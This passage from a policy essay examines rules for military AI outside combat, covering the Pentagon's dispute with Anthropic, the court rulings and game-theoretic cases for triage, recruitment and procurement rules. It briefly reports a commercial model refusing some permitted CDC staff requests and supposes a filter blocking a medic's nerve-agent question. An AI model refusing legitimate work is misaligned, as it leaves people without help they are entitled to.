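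Endorsing governments also promised to keep meeting. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes their work as holding exchanges between experts, sharing best practice and helping countries with less experience.

It is unclear whether the United States still follows the Declaration's ten measures, because a government can abandon a political commitment without announcing it. Wider US policy on military AI has changed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and a month later the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña text. Neither step contradicts the measures, most of which an army concerned only with effectiveness would want anyway. But a government that no longer promotes them is unlikely to press others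 to carry them out.

### What armed forces were using in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent use outside combat is office work. The Pentagon runs a platform called GenAI.mil, where staff can use commercial AI models on unclassified tasks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports mixed views from officials who use it. One had told his team to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him. Another said that with a commercial model at home he could finish in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil couldn't read his inbox and he couldn't build agents on it.

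The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate. It also suggests that the main problem so far is software that does too little. In July a Pentagon task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, but in September this official still couldn't build one at work, so access evidently varied from office to office.

Safety features can cause failures too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a U.S. civilian agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Military doctors could easily have the same problem. For example, a filter may block a medic's question about how a nerve agent affects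 the lungs because it resembles a question from someone planning an attack.

There is much less public evidence on AI for repairs, triage, recruitment and border surveillance. In December 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, found that the armed services had made limited progress in predicting equipment breakdowns and didn't consistently measure whether the predictions worked. Without error rates, negotiators could agree to require "reliable" triage software, but not on how often it may be wrong.

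### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fullest public record of a government resisting limits on military AI comes from the US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had let American defence and intelligence agencies use Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the surveillance ban applies mostly outside combat.

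That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance. For example, an agency might lawfully buy people's location histories, and software could read everyone's, while an analyst might read only a few dozen a day.

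On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke a law to compel it to supply Claude, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two different laws.

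The Pentagon worried about who controlled the software. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote its justification, said Anthropic could change its model or disable it during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

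Anthropic replied that it had no way to interfere. Once the military installs a model, the company can't see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down, so it has no technical means of enforcing its two limits.

Two federal courts then reached opposite results, mostly because they applied different laws:

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
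| Did Anthropic fit? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish it for its views? | Yes | No |
| Result | For Anthropic, ending one designation and the wider bans | For the Pentagon, keeping the other designation |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". The government was also working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's hacking model.

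The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives didn't matter. Even if the company couldn't change an installed model, it shaped each new version through training, and the military would need new versions. The majority worried that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law targeted deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

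On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The practical result may not change much, because by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models.

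The Pentagon could have signed the contract and quietly ignored its limits, since Anthropic had no means of checking. It fought the limits instead, which suggests that it took them seriously or objected to a supplier setting them. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military decisions, and Michael recalled being told that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for permission to make an exception. The Pentagon may therefore have objected without planning to do either of the things that Anthropic prohibited. Even so, the dispute shows that a government may reject a limit on surveillance even when it comes from a friendly company with no inspectors.

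### Whether rules outside combat are easier

There are reasonable arguments for starting outside combat. An army gains little by cheating on a rule about payroll software, and in the repeated game a smaller gain from cheating makes a promise easier to keep. People also have more time to check the AI's output. A recruiter with 200 applications can spend five minutes on each and finish within three working days, whereas the officer with 200 targets to approve had only 18 seconds for each. Armies could also borrow existing civilian standards for hospitals, employers and aircraft mechanics.

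Some uses of military AI outside combat leave as little time for decisions as targeting does, such as triage in a field hospital with two surgeons and forty wounded soldiers. Civilian standards may also fit military uses badly. A triage program trained on civilian cases, such as car crashes and heart attacks, may misjudge blast injuries.

A general would probably object that logistics wins wars. Suppose an army has 1,000 trucks, of which 700 work on a typical day. If better repair software raises that number to 850, the army gains as much as it would from buying 214 more trucks. No government would let a rival limit software that does this. But the objection doesn't apply to a promise to test the software, because testing doesn't reduce the number of working trucks and probably increases it.

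Surveillance is harder to limit, because an intelligence agency that stops collecting may miss the preparations for an attack. Even Anthropic's limit protected only Americans, which is natural for an American company but useless to a Chinese negotiator. The United States has also long maintained that the main human rights treaty on privacy doesn't bind it outside its own territory. Rivals might still agree on a narrow rule for shared borders, such as having a person confirm an alarm before troops move, since neither wants a false alarm to start a battle.

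Recruitment has the opposite problem, because a rival doesn't care enough. If China's army screens its applicants unfairly, the American army loses nothing and could hardly retaliate by mistreating its own applicants. Suppose screening fairly lowers an army's payoff by 1 point, and the other army's fair screening adds nothing to it. Each army then does better by not screening fairly, whatever its rival does, and no amount of patience or inspection changes that.

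Self-interest can lead an army to fix a biased recruitment program. Suppose 2,000 of an army's 10,000 qualified applicants come from one region, and its program wrongly rejects 30 percent of them but only 10 percent of everyone else. The army loses 400 good soldiers because of the higher rate, so it has a reason to fix the program without a foreign government's promise. Human rights treaties face the same difficulty. Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that they work mainly by giving citizens something to use against their own governments in courts and in politics.

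Medical triage is more promising than any of these because armies treat each other's wounded. An army's software may sort captured soldiers alongside its own, so the enemy has a strong interest in the result. Suppose each army loses 1 point by treating prisoners fairly and gains 3 when the enemy treats its captured soldiers fairly. If both comply, each scores 2. An army that cheats alone scores 3, and if both cheat, each scores 0. By the formula used earlier, an army complies if the weight it gives to the time after discovery is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or one third, compared with one half in the original example.

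Armies could also test such a rule in peacetime. Each would run the same invented patients through its software twice, changing only their nationality, and see whether the order of treatment changed. The software could still be biased indirectly. A program that relies on digital medical records might rank prisoners lower because they don't have them, so some of the invented patients should have no records.

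Compliance would be harder to establish in war, but the Red Cross has a right to visit prisoners of war, and its doctors could check whether the prisoners' treatment follows the rule. Governments often refuse access despite this right. Even so, few other rules for military software would give outsiders any legal right to check compliance.

### Rules that don't depend on a rival

Where reciprocity is weak, rival governments can still get similar rules by separately adopting a shared standard. American and Chinese experts already sit on the same international committee for AI standards, and either army could apply a civilian standard to its repair or payroll software without asking the other. The main weakness is that a standard often describes procedures, so an army can hold every required meeting about bias and still reject the wrong people.

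Procurement rules are more forceful because a supplier that breaks a contract can lose its payment. A defence ministry could refuse to buy triage software unless the supplier reported its error rate for each kind of injury. The ministry could do this without diplomacy, and the same clause would apply to every company that wanted the contract. But procurement rules can loosen limits on military AI just as effectively. Hegseth's January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The next secretary can delete such a rule unless Congress makes it law.

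Suppliers are unlikely to fill the gap alone. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and Michael now wants several models available so that the Pentagon never depends on one. Having backups is good engineering, but it weakens the bargaining position of any company that wants to set conditions. If five companies could do the work and each had an independent 60 percent chance of refusing to drop a limit, the chance that all five would refuse is about 8 percent.

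Allies can agree to more than rivals can because each has benefits it can withhold from the others. Rosen suggests that NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence partners share their methods for legal reviews and codes of conduct. The Pentagon's AI Partnership for Defense, which had 16 member countries when Kahn wrote, already provides a forum for this.

Intelligence partners also already have a way to deal with old data ending up in new target lists. Under a practice called originator control, an agency that receives a secret must ask the country that supplied it before passing it on or using it for another purpose. Allies could extend this rule to AI, so that one country would need permission to use a map made by another's software in peacetime in its own targeting program. The supplier could then warn, for example, that the map's labels were seven months old. The supplier would still have to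 trust its ally to ask, but an ally caught breaking the rule could lose access to future maps.

Host-nation agreements, which set the terms for foreign troops on a country's soil, offer the clearest bargain, because the visiting army wants the base and the host can ask for something in return. Under NATO's 1951 agreement, visiting forces must already respect the host's law. A host could, for example, also require that cameras at the gate not identify passers-by, that the base delete ordinary footage after 30 days, and that a local inspector be allowed to check the settings twice a year. The inspector would see little of military value, since anyone on the street can see where the cameras point.

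Some host governments would not ask for this. A government that spies on its own citizens may welcome foreign forces with better cameras and request a copy of the footage, and a small country that depends on foreign troops for its defence may be afraid to insist.
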